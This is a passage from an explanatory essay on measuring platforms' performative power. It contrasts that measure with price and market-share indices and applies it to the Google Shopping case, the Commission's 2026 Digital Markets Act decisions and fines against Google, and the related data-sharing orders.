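A platform that exaggerates its forecast bears all of the resulting error. The exaggeration also makes behaviour more predictable, but this effect is spread over all the platforms' viewers, and each platform causes only a small part of it. A platform therefore gains less from exaggerating as the number of platforms grows.

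When there are very many platforms, each has almost no power on its own, but together they raise the share of fans who watch from 70% to 76.7%. The steering gain over a flat forecast is still 0.036, half of the total gain. An investigator who measured the platforms one at a time would miss this joint effect.

Firms may act together without an explicit agreement. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership, where the same few large investors hold shares in many competitors.

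### Prices and market shares

Competition authorities usually start from prices or market shares. The Lerner index, for example, is the gap between a firm's price and its marginal cost, divided by the price. It is undefined for a video platform that charges viewers nothing, because the price is zero. Hardt and colleagues instead object that nobody knows what a competitive digital market would look like, quoting the economist Jacques Crémer's remark that "we have lost the competitive benchmark."

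Market share is a good guide to performative power only when people rarely switch. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squares of the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Two equal firms score 5,000, which suggests a very concentrated market. But in the two-platform model above, each of those firms has zero performative power, because its creators would leave at once if it became stricter. In the mixture economy, where people don't respond to better terms, both the index and each firm's power are inversely proportional to the number of firms.

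Market shares also count an abandoned account the same as one in daily use, and they are wrong if the regulator overlooks a competitor. A measurement of how people respond would still reflect that competitor, because some people would leave for it. Such a measurement also picks up habits that the older measures ignore, such as using only one service or finding it hard to stop watching.

To measure performative power, a regulator must choose a population, a set of actions and a distance instead of defining a market. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues accept that these choices are at the investigator's discretion and require substantial knowledge of the field. There is also no agreed level at which power becomes excessive, and they consider it an open question how the measure would fit into existing law.

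### The Google Shopping case

*The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine* (Kirkwood, 2026) traces the dispute to 2010, when the European Commission opened a competition case over how prominently Google displayed its own services in search results. Google had changed its ranking so that rival comparison-shopping sites, which list prices from many sellers, appeared lower among the ordinary results, often by several places. It also displayed its own shopping service in illustrated boxes that rivals could not use.

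In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for abusing its dominance in search. The General Court of the European Union dismissed Google's challenge, and the Court of Justice upheld that ruling in 2024. According to Kirkwood, the Court confirmed that favouring one's own service can be an abuse in itself if it restricts competition on the merits.

Demotion takes traffic from a rival only if people follow the ranking, so the Commission analysed how clicks depended on position and display. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call this analysis the technical centrepiece of the case. Among its objections on appeal, Google alleged errors in the method. The Powermeter experiment, which found a similar effect for a two-place drop, ended in January 2024, more than six years after the fine, so the Commission could not have relied on it.

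Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how such an experiment could inform a future case. A rival also gets visitors from elsewhere, so the effect on its business is smaller than the effect on its clicks from Google. In their thought experiment, 80% of a site's referrals come from Google, and in 70% of those the site is one of the top two results. Powermeter found that combining a one-place drop with ads and shopping boxes removed up to 66% of the first result's clicks. They assume the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, and apply the smaller figure to both. Google could then redirect

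0.8 × 0.7 × (0.8 × 0.66) ≈ 30%

of the site's traffic.

The 66% comes from a small number of searches and includes the effect of ads, which were not part of the conduct described above. Using the 53% that Powermeter measured for a drop combined with shopping boxes but no ads gives 24%, and using the 44% for a drop alone gives 20%. The calculation also assumes that people who no longer click on the site in Google's results don't reach it some other way.

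The 80% figure is realistic for this industry. According to the Commission's decision, up to 82% of traffic to comparison-shopping sites in the European Economic Area came through Google. If Google supplied only 10% of a site's traffic, the same ranking change would redirect less than 4% of the site's traffic.

### The 2026 decision on self-preferencing

The European Union later banned self-preferencing in the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that imposes duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. Google had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the European Commission opened proceedings less than three weeks later. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found, in *Case DMA.100193* (2026), that Google Search ranks Google's own services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. The decision covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games.

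The fine for this was €460 million. IT-Online's *Google hit with $1bn fine in Europe* (2026) describes a second fine on the same day, of €430 million, for "anti-steering" practices. Google had restricted app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its Play Store, which is a different sense of "steering" from the one used so far.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, after which Google could face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover. Google had already begun testing changes to its results page, and the Commission considered the changes for free shopping, hotel and flight services to be substantial progress. The two sides were still discussing how the decision applies to Google's AI search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said it was considering an appeal.

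The ban applies to how a gatekeeper ranks services, so the Commission does not have to prove how many clicks the ranking moved. Measurements of performative power may therefore be more useful for checking a remedy, a use that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suggest, than for proving a breach. A regulator could run the same randomised experiment before and after Google changes its page. The results could also help in disputes over the older case. Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse* reports that Google has denied before a tribunal that it still puts rival shopping sites at a disadvantage.

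A browser extension could randomly hide AI-generated answers and measure how many more clicks the ordinary results get, as Powermeter did with shopping boxes. This would work less well for a service that replaces the list of results, because hiding the answer would leave nothing to compare it with.

### Data for rivals and data for researchers

On 16 July 2026 the Commission also ordered Google to share anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views with eligible rival search providers. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) says the order covers AI services that include online search. According to Mint's *Google challenges EU search-data order* (2026), sharing is due to start in January 2027, but Google appealed on 28 September, arguing that the data could expose private information. The Commission's safeguards include removing exact times, filtering out very long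 or unusual queries, and altering the interaction data before release.

This order serves competitors rather than researchers, but a separate law, the Digital Services Act, lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks.

To measure performative power, researchers with logs from a fixed ranking would also need records of randomised rankings or the ranking scores, unless they rearranged the page in users' own browsers, as Powermeter did.

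### Power that helps and power that harms

Hardt and colleagues describe performative power as a "potential for harm to users" and propose using it to flag markets that deserve further investigation. They say showing actual harm requires further arguments. The data must cover something that matters to people, the distance measure must reflect how much better or worse off they are, and the action set must include what the firm really does.

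The creator example meets these conditions when the platform raises its cutoff from 40 to 45 minutes. Across all channels, video lengths change by 0.5 minutes on average, and creators lose the equivalent of 0.5 minutes on average. If the platform then lowers the cutoff to 40, lengths change by the same 0.5 minutes, but creators gain what they had lost. Performative power is the same in both cases because the distance has no sign.

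Viewers may also want the opposite of what creators want. The share of promoted channels that hold their audience is 57.5% under the 40-minute cutoff, 60% under the 45-minute cutoff, and 50% with two competing platforms and a 25-minute cutoff. The rule that burdens creators most also gives viewers the best recommendations, so a regulator who measured only the burden on creators would miss a benefit to viewers.

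Search has the same complication, because a search engine that puts the most relevant page first moves clicks towards that page, as most users would want. Powermeter found signs that Google's usual order reflects relevance better than the alternatives it tested. A large position effect shows that Google could favour its own services, but not that it has done so or that users are worse off.

Google argues that the new rules make its products worse. In Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*, Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, says the company has to remove features Europeans love, such as instant hotel prices. Google has an obvious interest in this claim, and a click experiment can't test it, because people click more on whatever the page displays most prominently. A regulator could test it by randomly hiding the hotel price boxes from some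 users and comparing what the two groups paid for their rooms and how long they took to book.
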